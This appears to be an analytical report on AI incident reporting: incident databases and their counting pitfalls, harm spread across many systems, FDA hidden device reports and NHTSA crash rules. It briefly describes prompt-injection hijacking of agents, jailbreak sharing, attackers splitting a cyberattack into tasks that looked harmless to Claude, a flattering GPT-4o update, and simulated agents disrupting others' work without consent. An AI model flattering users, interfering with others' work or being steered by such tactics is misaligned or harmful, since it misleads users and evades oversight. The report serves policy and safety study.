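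The largest group of individual harms, with 475 incidents, concerned how AI depicted children or affected their dignity. Of these, 447, a third of the whole collection, involved sexualisation or sexual exploitation. Psychological harm was next with 409 incidents, and physical harm accounted for 85. In 112 incidents, the sources did not support any category of individual harm.

A technical failure of the model was the main problem in 196 incidents. In 779, the main problem was how people or organisations had deployed, governed or used the system, and another 297 involved misuse. If these proportions are even roughly right, a reporting scheme limited to technical malfunctions would exclude most of the collection.

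Jiao and colleagues also conclude that harm to one child often accompanies harm to society. This is hard to assess because the coding method called for a societal harm in every incident, and only two incidents lack one. The link is convincing in some cases, such as fake nude images that spread through a school, but the total is weak evidence of how common the link is.

The researchers acknowledge that their method favours sudden, visible events. Dependence on a chatbot, subtle persuasion and long-term emotional problems rarely produce an event that a journalist can report, so the study probably undercounts them. In one case it did include, a 14-year-old boy formed a relationship with a chatbot character over several months and then died by suicide. The researchers coded the harm as loss of life. If he had become isolated and unhappy but lived, there might have been no incident to code.

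Some slow harm does appear in the data. Addiction or compulsive use was the most common type of psychological harm, with 79 incidents, but no incidents fell into the codebook's category for desensitisation. The study can't show whether that kind of harm is rare or just hard to report, and nobody interviewed the children.

### Checks before quoting a figure

1. Find out what the figure counts. In March 2025 the AIID held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them, and some incidents had one report while others had as many as 58. Anyone who mistakes reports for incidents will overstate the total almost five times.
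2. Check whether potential harms are in the total. Hazards make up 37% of AIM's 14,530 entries.
3. Open the entries, or at least a sample of them, and look for duplicates, safety tests and articles about general trends. In the chatbot search, this reduced AIM's 77 entries for 2025 to three.
4. Look for changes of method. AIM switched to language models in November 2024 and has been relabelling its older entries. In the AIID, a company's count can rise because editors merged two versions of its name. Write down the date of the download.
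5. Distinguish shares from numbers. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while systems that generate images, video or voices grew to about half of all reported incidents. If one kind of incident rises from 50 out of 100 to 75 out of 300, its share halves although there are more of them. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* also tracks shares, and these are shares of media coverage rather than of harm.
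6. Ask who scored the severity and what they scored. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that incidents with moderate or high scores in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. A language model gave those scores on the basis of published reports, and each score applies to an entry, whether it had one victim or thousands. It would also help to know how much the total number of entries grew that year.
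7. Don't treat overlapping databases as independent evidence. The MIT Tracker and the AIID contain the same incidents, and AIM probably draws on much of the same news.
8. Consider whether the harm could have passed the six filters before reading anything into a low number. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has noted that only one incident scored above "negligible" for direct environmental damage. AI may seldom damage the environment directly, but a slow leak that nobody traced to a faulty model would not be in the database either.

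## Finding harm that spans several systems, deployments or a sector

An entry in an incident database starts with someone who saw what happened. But with some AI harms, everyone involved sees only a small part, such as one job rejection or one petrol price. Finding these harms requires combining evidence that different parties hold, and few reporting channels allow for that.

### Channels confined to one product or contract

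The nearest reporting channel for someone who notices a fault is often a contract with the vendor or the developer's own programme. A bookkeeper at one of the 4,000 firms whose accounts the faulty update corrupted might hear of the same problem at two others.

Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum*, part of its commercial terms, requires the company to notify a customer within 48 hours of becoming aware of a "Security Breach". This means a breach of Anthropic's security that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of "Customer Personal Data", or to unauthorised access to it. Anthropic would have to notify the firm if thieves copied the firm's payroll from Anthropic's servers. The addendum would not require a notice if an update made the model miscalculate and corrupt the accounts, because the alteration has to result from a breach of security. Anthropic also has to notify only the affected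 customer. The bookkeeper can complain, but the addendum gives her no way to report the other two firms' losses and no right to know how many customers have the same fault.

Developers' programmes accept reports from outsiders, but only about the developers' own products. OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March for "AI abuse and safety risks across our products". It accepts reports of harmful actions by agents if the harm is plausible and material, so the bookkeeper could use it if one of OpenAI's own agents had corrupted the accounts. It is less clear whether she could use it if another company had built the bookkeeping tool on OpenAI's model.

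The programme also covers web pages and messages whose hidden instructions hijack a user's agent, but only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. This threshold helps engineers reproduce a fault, but it excludes an attack that works once in a thousand attempts, which would still harm about 1,000 people if it reached a million. A researcher whose attack worked on agents from three developers could send OpenAI only the findings about OpenAI's agent. Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its restrictions) are out of scope.

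The third kind of channel is a clause in a government contract. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, has a clause for large language models that took effect on 19 October 2026. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), contractors must report an incident affecting a model used in the contract if the incident "may affect the confidentiality, integrity, or availability of Government Data". The June draft would have covered incidents at any contractor handling government data, including third parties. Under the final clause, a contractor that sees the same model fail at a bank does not have to report the failure unless the fault may also affect the government's data.

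The government's data includes the model's output, so one could argue that corrupted accounts affect the data's "integrity". But MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describes the duty as covering security incidents, which suggests a narrower reading. Another part of the clause fits a faulty update better. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that contractors have seven days to tell the government about a material change that makes a model's output more biased or less truthful, weakens its safeguards or degrades its performance. This requirement applies even without a break-in. However, Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that a contractor that builds on another company's model may depend on that company to learn of the change.

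### What frontier developers tell each other

Companies can also share information directly. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to do so voluntarily. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* names six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. What they share must belong to one of three categories:

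- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- Threats of unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulation of them, including information about likely attackers and their methods.
- Capabilities of concern, which could cause large-scale harm to society, such as help with biological weapons or hacking.

This exchange suits a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, which a single company's programme would record only in part. The bookkeeping fault fits much less well. The first category mentions flaws that compromise a model's "intended functionality", but the agreement is about risks to national security and public safety, and its examples are mostly attacks. A hiring tool that rejected the same people at 100 employers would fit the categories even less well.

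The bookkeeper could not send anything anyway, because *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes sharing as "restricted to FMF member firms." The Frontier Model Forum calls this scope "deliberately narrow" and argues that it brings together the teams that can fix a problem and gives them information they can use. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security.

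The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, and that this has improved their security. Outsiders can't easily check how much difference it made. In its late 2025 review of the companies' practices, the Future of Life Institute called the details of how the information-sharing agreement is implemented and used "unclear".

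### Four patterns and who holds the evidence

Harm spread across several systems, deployments or a sector follows at least four patterns. Each tends to fail one or two of the five tests for inclusion in a scheme's records, most often the counting rule.

| Pattern | Who holds the evidence | Test most likely to fail | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model fault at many deployers | The developer knows what changed, and each deployer knows its own losses | Counting rule | An observed fault, without a measured total of harm |
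| Systems with different owners react to each other | Each owner has its own logs, and sometimes a market regulator can get everyone's | Size and cause | Observed in fuel and financial markets, simulated for AI agents |
| Many organisations reject the same people | The vendor has results from all its clients, and each applicant has only their own | Counting rule, and often kind of harm | Observed at 156 employers, with an added simulation |
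| Harm builds up slowly | Often nobody has the whole series | Size and cause, and counting rule | Mostly simulated |

### One fault at many deployers

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the evidence an investigator needs after an AI agent causes harm: logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Different companies may hold different parts of this evidence. For example, a clinic may have the logs of its assistant, while only the developer knows how it trained the model.

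They warn that a fault in the system itself can cause "entire classes of incidents". On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it excessively flattering. The cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected that several changes had each looked beneficial but had done damage together. The company later rolled the update back for everyone.

That fault was real, but Ezell and colleagues do not estimate how many people it harmed. One deployer could have worked out little about it alone. A company whose assistant began praising customers' bad plans might have blamed its own instructions to the model, and its logs could not have shown that other companies had the same problem on the same day.

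If 500 companies each reported a minor problem with the same model to a different authority, the records could show 500 small incidents with no sign of a common cause. A regulator could match the reports if each one gave the model's version and the time of the failure, but a scheme that rejects small incidents would never receive them. The developer is in a much better position to link such cases, provided that deployers tell it what they see, which the EU AI Act does not yet require.

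### Systems that react to each other

Pricing software can track competitors' prices and respond within minutes, and the competitors' software can respond in turn. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) cites Germany's fuel market, where prices rose after algorithms began reacting to each other, although nobody had explicitly coordinated them.

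In the 2020 version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues studied real petrol stations. They could not see which stations had bought pricing software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as how often a station changed its prices each day. After adoption, margins rose by about 9% on average, but not at stations without local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by about 28% if both did.

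Neither station's records would reveal this effect. An owner would see working software and slightly higher profits, while a driver would lose a few euros a month. The researchers could compare stations only because German law already required stations to report price changes to the competition authority. They still had to infer which stations used the software, so the study is strong evidence of a pattern but could not prove that a particular station's algorithm had overcharged a particular driver.

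In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by nearly a trillion dollars within minutes as automated trading systems reacted to each other. That September, the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, jointly reported that one trader had used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

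Each program followed its own rules, and only an authority that could demand records from many firms could reconstruct what the programs did together. The cause was still disputed. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader who had placed large orders without intending to complete them, and argued that his orders had contributed to the crash. The losses were real, although most prices recovered the same day. Many people would not call a program with such a simple rule AI.

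The evidence for newer AI agents comes from simulations. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents choosing between two services, one with room for six jobs and the other for two. If all nine choose the larger service, six jobs get done and two places stay empty. If each agent chose independently at random, using the best probabilities, the group would complete an average of 7.40 of the eight possible jobs. Groups of agents from five different models left capacity unused after seeing the same record of past successes.

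The researchers then gave the agents numbers they could use to vary their choices. Groups wasted less when each of the nine agents received a different number than when all nine received the same one. For two of the models, Sol and Gemini, the agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, but the groups' results differed markedly. An investigator who read only one agent's log could therefore find nothing wrong.

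*Worse Together* (2026) tests four simulated settings with limited resources. In one, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent drawing on a shared computing budget too small for all their jobs. Across the settings, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Runs in which agents interfered with each other's work without consent usually scored higher overall than runs without interference. A reporting scheme that recorded only the group's total result could therefore miss harm to people whose work the agents disrupted.

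### The same people rejected everywhere

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many organisations rely on the same or similar algorithms. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) hypothesised that if systems share components, more people will receive the same result everywhere, good or bad.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) looked for harm across deployments in the records of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for other firms. The data cover 3.4 million applicants and 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games, and a model compares their results with those of current employees in the role. The company reuses an applicant's results for 330 days, so one bad session can affect several applications.

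Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them, and of those who applied to ten, 4% were not recommended for any. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If every position had rejected people independently at that rate, about 3% of applicants would have been rejected from all four positions and 0.02% from all ten. This comparison is rough because some positions are much harder to get than others, but the researchers' baseline accounts for that, and the observed rate of rejection from every position was significantly higher than the baseline at every number of applications. Some rejections were directly linked because employers shared 42 of the models, and a model that rejected an applicant at one company would reject the same applicant at another.

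Some of these people may have suited none of the jobs they applied for. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. In that experiment, the number of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. But the researchers had tried to make the applications equally appealing, so the experiment can't show how often real applicants, who differ much more, would be rejected everywhere without a shared vendor.

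A simulation partly answers this. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models, and each applicant received at least 52 recommendations, so none was rejected by every model. If people applied more widely than they actually did, but not everywhere, they would need 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

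The study also found possible racial discrimination that did not show in the combined figures. Under US guidelines, a group's selection rate warrants scrutiny if it is less than 80% of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 90%. When the researchers tested each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the standard for Black applicants, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. A regulator would therefore need to combine data across employers to find people rejected everywhere, but separate it by position to find discrimination.

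Only the vendor could do both. An employer sees only its own applicants, and an applicant may not know that one company screened all the applications. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes Kyle Behm, who was rejected repeatedly before he learned that every firm had used the same algorithm. It seemed to have marked him down because of a mental health condition.

The severity of the harm is harder to establish. Most people in the pymetrics data applied only once through the company and may have found work elsewhere, so the study does not show that anyone was shut out of the labour market. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* also raises the question of whether a feasible alternative would exclude fewer people or just different ones. Answering that requires first detecting the pattern, which a scheme that records one rejection at a time will not reveal.

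### Harm that builds up slowly

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how AI agents managing water supply for several companies can together take more from a shared reservoir than it can sustain, even though each agent acts rationally for its own company. Every withdrawal might be within the rules. The reservoir's operator can see the level falling but would need the companies' separate logs to explain why, and there may be no particular day on which an incident occurred.

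Simulated agents often behave this way. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that in the GovSim benchmark, most groups of language models failed to preserve a renewable resource they shared. Later research found that the results depend on the norms the agents form, how power is divided between them and the mechanisms for sustaining cooperation. Real reservoirs usually have an operator who can limit withdrawals, so GovSim's failure rate is a poor estimate of how often agents would deplete one in practice.

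There are real examples of harm that spans several systems, but the harm is hard to measure. Fernández Ashman and colleagues describe how the Russian network Pravda planted pro-Kremlin stories that several AI models then repeated as fact, but they don't estimate how many people this misled. They also cite a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which state-linked attackers divided their work into tasks that each looked harmless to Claude. Anthropic could eventually connect the steps because they had all passed through its model. If the attackers had used a different company's model for each step, no developer would have had the full sequence.

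### Whether the EU's draft guidance assumes one system and one event

In January 2026, Fernández Ashman and colleagues argued that the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 has a "worrying loophole" because it is framed around one faulty system and one occurrence. They want the guidance to state that systems can behave unexpectedly when they interact, and to cover cumulative harm across networks and communities. They also object that the guidance gives users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report. Companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose models must give outsiders a way to report incidents, but those reports go to the company.

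The draft's "but for" test handles harm from interacting systems better than this criticism implies. In the German towns with two petrol stations, margins rose only when both stations used pricing software. Removing either program would have prevented the increase, so each counts as a cause.

The critics are right about cases where more systems contribute to a harm than were needed to cause it, because the test fails there. Suppose 100 agents drain a reservoir and 60 would have been enough. Removing any one agent would change almost nothing, so each provider can say its own agent was not the cause, even though the agents together caused all the damage.

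Several of their own examples would stay outside Article 73 even if the Commission rewrote the guidance. Fuel pricing and share trading are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and guidance can't add them. The cyberattack involved a general-purpose model, so Article 55 and the Code are the more natural route. In their most relevant example, which is hypothetical, someone feeds false data to the connected AI systems that control a power grid, causing outages that spread. Those systems could be high-risk, and each provider might see only its own system responding normally to the data it received.

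### Harm that other regulators already watch

One reply to the critics is that AI incident reporting is the wrong tool for much of this harm. Germany's competition authority already had the fuel prices, and the US market regulators could demand trading records. Medical device authorities receive reports about faulty devices with or without AI. A new duty to report would add little in these cases, and it would fall on companies that cannot see the harm. A petrol station's owner can't report collusion between algorithms without knowing what software competing stations use.

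The Frontier Model Forum, whose members would have to file the reports, shares Wei and Heim's worry about receiving too many doubtful ones, and adds that companies interpret a broad or vague definition differently. This is a reasonable objection to a duty to report any "systemic" harm, because two companies could easily apply that term in opposite ways. The Forum would leave near misses and other early warnings to voluntary sharing.

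The reply is most convincing for financial markets, where regulators have the data and the power to act. It is weaker for fuel because competition law mainly prohibits agreements between companies. An authority that sees algorithms push fuel prices up may therefore find that nobody broke the law.

The reply is least convincing for hiring. New York City requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, but its guidance lets a vendor combine data from many employers, and combining data hid the differences at pymetrics. Employers also have discretion over whether the city's law applies to them. A 2025 federal executive order has put the legal theory behind the 80% standard under scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues could study the problem only because pymetrics gave them access to its data, and that access ended in December 2025.

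A vendor like pymetrics could make a useful report, since it can use its own data to calculate how many people all its clients rejected. The developer of a faulty model could do much the same once deployers had told it about their losses. In the petrol station and reservoir cases, no company has the other companies' records, so a regulator that waits for a report may never receive one and would have to collect the prices or water levels itself.

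## Estimating how far exclusions distort recorded severity

AI incident reporting schemes often miss harm that no single company can see, so their records misrepresent how severe incidents are. Nobody can measure this error directly, because that would require a list of the missing events. But someone who knows a scheme's rules can work out whether they raise or lower the average recorded severity, and how much harm would have to be missing to change a conclusion.

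### The inclusion formula

Imagine sorting all of a year's harmful events by how much harm each one did. At each level of severity, an event has some chance of inclusion in the scheme's records. Recorded harm is a sum over the levels:

*Recorded harm = sum of (true number of events × chance of inclusion × harm per event)*

Without its last factor, the formula gives the number of recorded events. Dividing recorded harm by that number gives the average recorded severity. The chance of inclusion is zero for any event the rules exclude. For other events, it depends on the earlier filters that Mengesha and colleagues describe, such as whether anyone detects and discloses the harm.

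In a hypothetical year, AI systems cause 1,105 harmful events. A strict reporting scheme covers only single-system events that do at least 10 units of harm. A broad scheme covers all single-system events, however small. This example assumes that every event a scheme covers is reported to it.

| Kind of event | Number | Harm of each | Total harm | Strict scheme | Broad scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
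| Minor, single system | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | Excluded | Admitted |
| Moderate, single system | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | Admitted | Admitted |
| Severe, spread across systems | 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | Excluded | Excluded |

The two sets of records then look like this:

| | All events | Strict scheme | Broad scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 1,105 | 100 | 1,100 |
| Total harm | 7,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Average harm | 6.3 | 10 | 1.8 |
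| Share of all harm | 100% | 14% | 29% |
| Worst event | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |

Both schemes omit the five worst events. The strict scheme misses 86% of the harm, yet it overstates average severity by more than half. The broad scheme records twice as much harm as the strict one but greatly understates average severity.

The recorded average is too high when a scheme captures a larger share of the harm than of the events, and too low when it captures a smaller share. The strict scheme's average is too high because it captures 14% of the harm but only 9% of the events, while the broad scheme's is too low because it captures 29% of the harm and nearly all the events. A high average is therefore no evidence that a scheme captures the worst cases, since it may only mean that the scheme excludes mild ones.

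The weak point of the example is the figure of five severe events, which is pure assumption. With fewer of them, both schemes do much better:

| Severe events in the year | Share of harm in the strict scheme | Share of harm in the broad scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 14% | 29% |

Each scheme's records would be the same in all three cases, so studying them more closely would not show which one applies. The evidence has to come from another source, as it did when researchers used one vendor's data to find job applicants whom every employer had rejected.

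Real schemes usually capture part of a category. Suppose a database built from news picks up 2% of minor events, half of moderate ones and 20% of severe ones. In a typical year it would hold 71 events, one of them severe, with an average harm of 21.4. In about one year in three it would miss all five severe events, and the average would drop to 7.4. An analyst comparing one year of each kind could report a large improvement when only the selection of events journalists noticed had changed.

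California's law resembles the strict scheme because most of its categories require an injury or mass harm. The AI Incident Database is closer to the broad scheme because it includes minor harm, but it normally requires a specific event. The match is loose, though, since the database includes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

### Estimating missing events from two databases

If two databases cover the same kind of event, their overlap gives an estimate of how many events both missed. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to estimate the size of animal populations they cannot see all at once.

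Suppose one database has 60 entries, another has 50, and 30 events appear in both. The smaller database then contains half of the larger one's events. If it also contains half of all events, its 50 entries imply a total of 100 (60 × 50 ÷ 30). Together the databases hold 80 different events, so about 20 are missing from both.

This works only if being in one database makes an event no more likely to be in the other. Databases built from news break that condition because they pick up the same famous cases and miss the same obscure ones. The overlap is then too large, which makes the estimate too low. For example, the MIT AI Incident Tracker holds the same incidents as the AI Incident Database, so an analyst who compared them would find a complete overlap and wrongly conclude that nothing was missing.

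Missed matches have the opposite effect. If the analyst failed to recognise 10 of the 30 shared events, the estimate would rise from 100 to 150. Such errors are likely with AI incidents, because one database may have a single entry for a scandal that another splits into several.

The most serious limitation is that the method cannot detect a kind of event that both databases exclude. If there were another 900 such events, the databases would still have 60 and 50 entries with 30 in common, and the estimate would still be 100, although the true total would be 1,000.

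An estimate can come close to the true number of events and still miss most of the harm. In the invented year, an analyst comparing two databases that use the broad scheme's rules and have patchy reporting might estimate 1,100 events. That is within 1% of the true number, but the five missing events did 71% of the harm. Overlap estimates don't show how much harm a scheme's scope leaves out, but they are still useful for judging underreporting within that scope, especially if the second source is something other than news, such as court filings or hospital records.

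### The denominator problem

Severity figures describe events that have already happened. To judge how dangerous a system is, people also need to know how many opportunities it had to cause harm, and for most AI systems nobody publishes that number. Santoro (2026) explains in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that a rate needs a numerator, the count of harms, and a denominator, the count of opportunities. If reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, or people may be detecting more failures, reporting more of those they detect, or using AI twice as much.

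Mengesha and colleagues estimate harm and exposure separately and compare their growth. Suppose reported injuries from a health chatbot rise from 100 to 200 while conversations rise from 1 million to 3 million. Injuries per million conversations then fall from 100 to about 67, a pattern they call "mitigating". If conversations and injuries per conversation had both risen, they would call the pattern "escalating".

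They also attach an uncertainty factor to each estimate. A factor of 2 around 3 million conversations means the true number is probably between 1.5 million and 6 million. At 1.5 million, the injury rate would be 133 per million, so it would have risen instead of fallen. They recommend giving no estimate if experts' plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100.

Trends are also more reliable than totals, but only while a scheme's rules and the habits of the people reporting stay the same. A scheme that always misses 90% of a certain harm can still show that the harm doubled, because the recorded 10% doubles too.

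Even with perfect data, someone has to choose the denominator for a rate of harm. Santoro's hardest case is medicine, where the denominator could be every output of a model, every clinical decision made with AI's help, or every patient visit in which an AI system was running. Suppose 12 patients come to harm in a hospital whose systems produced 3 million outputs, informed 60,000 decisions and were active in 10,000 visits. The rate is then 4, 200 or 1,200 per million, respectively. None of these rates would show that AI caused the harm, because that would require a comparison with care given without AI.

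Little data exists on the use of AI in hiring. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems, but employers do not have to disclose when they used AI in a decision, and vendors don't report their volume. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) notes that, more generally, private companies hold most information about how AI performs after release. A regulator could require exposure data along with incident reports, but the regulator with the most experience of automated vehicles has declined to do so.

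### Medical device reports that the public could not see

The events a reporting scheme excludes are usually impossible to inspect because nobody keeps a record of them, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did. Manufacturers must tell the FDA when a medical device may have harmed a patient, or has malfunctioned in a way likely to happen again. Individual reports go into MAUDE, a public database that medical experts use to spot dangerous devices. For about 20 years, the FDA also let some manufacturers send spreadsheets of events that never appeared in MAUDE, under a programme called alternative summary reporting.

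The Star Tribune reported that the FDA had granted more than 100 of these exemptions since 1999, each covering from 7 to 2.3 million events. Kaiser Health News reported that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the hidden repository since 2016. They included serious injuries and malfunctions involving about 100 devices, including surgical staplers and breathing machines. Deaths still had to be reported to MAUDE.

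The FDA formally ended the programme in June 2019 (MD+DI, 2019) and released the old records. Kaiser Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA’s Hidden Device Database* put the total at 5.7 million incidents, while ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports* counted more than 6 million reports. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, had earlier shown that breast implant makers used summary reports for thousands of apparent injuries. Further FDA disclosures raised that number above 350,000.

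Many of the hidden reports concerned common products. Dental implants accounted for 2.1 million, more than a third of the total by Kaiser Health News' count, and many others involved blood glucose meters. The FDA replied that about 10% of Americans have diabetes and that most of them use these meters several times a day. That is a fair point, because one would expect many reports about a device with billions of uses, and a report doesn't prove that the device was at fault. The agency also said that it had reserved the programme for well-understood problems so that its staff could concentrate on new ones.

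The defence explains why the FDA wanted fewer individual reports to read, but not why doctors could not see the totals. A surgeon choosing a stapler needs to know about well-understood faults too. Kaiser Health News reported that Douglas Kwazneski, a doctor who had seen a stapler malfunction, surveyed leading surgeons and found that more than two-thirds had experienced a malfunction or knew a colleague who had. The survey could not establish how often staplers failed, but it was evidence from outside the database that many surgeons knew of the problem.

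The exclusion would have distorted recorded severity in much the same way as the strict scheme. Suppose a device is involved in 10 deaths, 490 serious injuries and 9,500 malfunctions, and an exemption covers everything except the deaths. MAUDE would contain 10 reports, all of deaths. Anyone relying on it would think that the device rarely failed but killed the patient whenever it did, when only one event in 1,000 was a death. Real exemptions were often narrower, so the effect on most devices would have been smaller.

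Few outsiders could correct for the exclusion because so few people knew about it. Kaiser Health News' *FDA To End Program That Hid Millions Of Reports* found that experts in device failures, and even a recent head of the FDA, had not known about the programme.

For AI, the closest parallel is any rule that lets companies summarise familiar problems. The EU's Code of Practice already lets signatories group similar serious incidents in one report. A regulator that receives many similar reports, such as of chatbots inventing medical facts, might be tempted to allow more summarising. The FDA's experience suggests that a "well-known" category can grow to millions of events before outsiders notice.

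The case is a poor guide in two other respects. The FDA had the missing reports and could publish them, but if a law never required a report about an AI system, there may be no file to release. The case also shows only how a scheme can lose injuries and malfunctions. It offers no evidence about deaths, which stayed in the public database, or about harm spread across many systems, since each report concerned particular devices.

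### Which automated vehicle crashes the US regulator counts

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required crash reports from companies that make or operate automated vehicles since 2021. Its order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least under some conditions. Level 2 driver assistance controls steering and speed together while a human watches the road. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a report if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash on a public road and the crash met one of these thresholds:

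| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A tow-away | Within 5 days | Not reportable |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | Not reportable |
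| Lesser property damage | By the 15th of the next month, but only if the vehicle crashed alone or struck something | Not reportable |

A single death is enough to require a report under the order, which has no list of qualifying conduct and covers prototypes. Its main scope limit is its definition of a crash, which requires a physical impact. If a dozen driverless cars stalled at a junction and delayed an ambulance, the order would not require their operator to report it, even if the patient died.

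Before June 2025, the reporting thresholds were lower, and companies had to report tow-aways involving Level 2 systems and all property damage involving automated driving systems, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. They had one day rather than five to report the worst crashes. Several companies might have to report the same crash, and each had to file every month even if nothing had happened. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but criticised the amendment for dropping some reports while doing little about companies that underreport.

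The order runs for three years from 24 April 2025. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026), NHTSA asked the White House budget office to reinstate approval for collecting the reports and said it would keep the order unchanged for now. It rejected proposals to collect mileage and near misses, mainly because of the extra work. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. The law firm Sidley noted that this plan was on the Department of Transportation's agenda by spring 2025.

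### How the crash order's rules change the figures

NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable crashes a year involving automated driving systems and 3,704 involving Level 2 assistance. It has not published an estimate of how many crashes the 2025 amendment removed from reporting. The time companies spend on reports should fall by 39%, from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208, but part of the drop comes from simpler forms and fewer duplicates, so it doesn't show how many crashes are no longer reported.

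The direction of the effect is easier to establish. Suppose a fleet has 100 crashes, 10 of them serious, in each half of a year. If a new reporting threshold excludes 40 minor crashes from the second half, recorded crashes fall by 40% and the serious share rises from 10% to 17%. A reader could wrongly conclude from the total that the cars had become safer, or from the share that their crashes had become more severe. Comparing NHTSA's data from before and after June 2025 risks both mistakes.

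NHTSA defends the property damage rule by arguing that minor bumps seldom lead to an investigation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body, has evidence that many of the reported crashes are very minor. IIHS (2026) told NHTSA that it had excluded 25% of the records it examined because the incident happened off public roads, a human was driving, or there was no crash. Of the rest, 78% were milder than the crashes people typically report to the police. Only about one record in six was therefore comparable with police data. Averaging all the records would make automated vehicles' crashes look milder than human drivers' for reasons unrelated to the driving.

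The definition of a serious crash matters just as much. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) removed repeats and out-of-scope crashes from 3,773 filings about automated driving systems, leaving 2,450 distinct incidents from 2021 to August 2026. Jang then counted how many passed a severity floor of at least a suspected minor injury, an air bag deployment or a tow.

| What passes the severity floor | Crashes | Share of 2,450 |
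|---|---|---|
| Injury, air bag, or a tow of any vehicle | 1,052 | 43% |
| Injury, air bag, or a tow of the other vehicle | 384 | 16% |
| Injury or air bag only | 319 | 13% |

Counting every tow as serious more than triples the serious share. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did. Jang attributes the gap to operators' practice of collecting a car that can't resume driving itself, even if it has little damage. The automated vehicle is often stationary when another car hits it, so damage alone would not explain the pattern. AI incident reporting could have a similar problem if a scheme treated shutting down a service as a sign of severity, because the most cautious developers would then appear to have the worst incidents.

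Some crashes also look mild because the company's narrative leaves out an injury or air bag deployment. Jang had a language model read each narrative and judge whether a reasonable person would report the crash to the police. Of 241 crashes with a recorded injury, the model labelled 20 as not reportable, and in 18 of those the narrative never mentioned the injury. The same happened with 20 of 112 crashes in which an air bag had deployed. Jang could find the omissions because NHTSA's form records injuries and air bag deployments in separate fields. The OECD's monitor and the MIT tracker also use language models to score severity from written accounts, but they usually have no separate field to check against.

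Empty vehicles further complicate comparisons with human drivers, because more than half of the driverless crashes involved one. In the crashes that Jang compared, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless vehicles and 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless vehicle was carrying someone, the figure was 44%, so empty seats accounted for about 42% of the difference. The reduction in injuries is a real benefit, but not all of it comes from better driving.

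### Crashes that manufacturers never hear about

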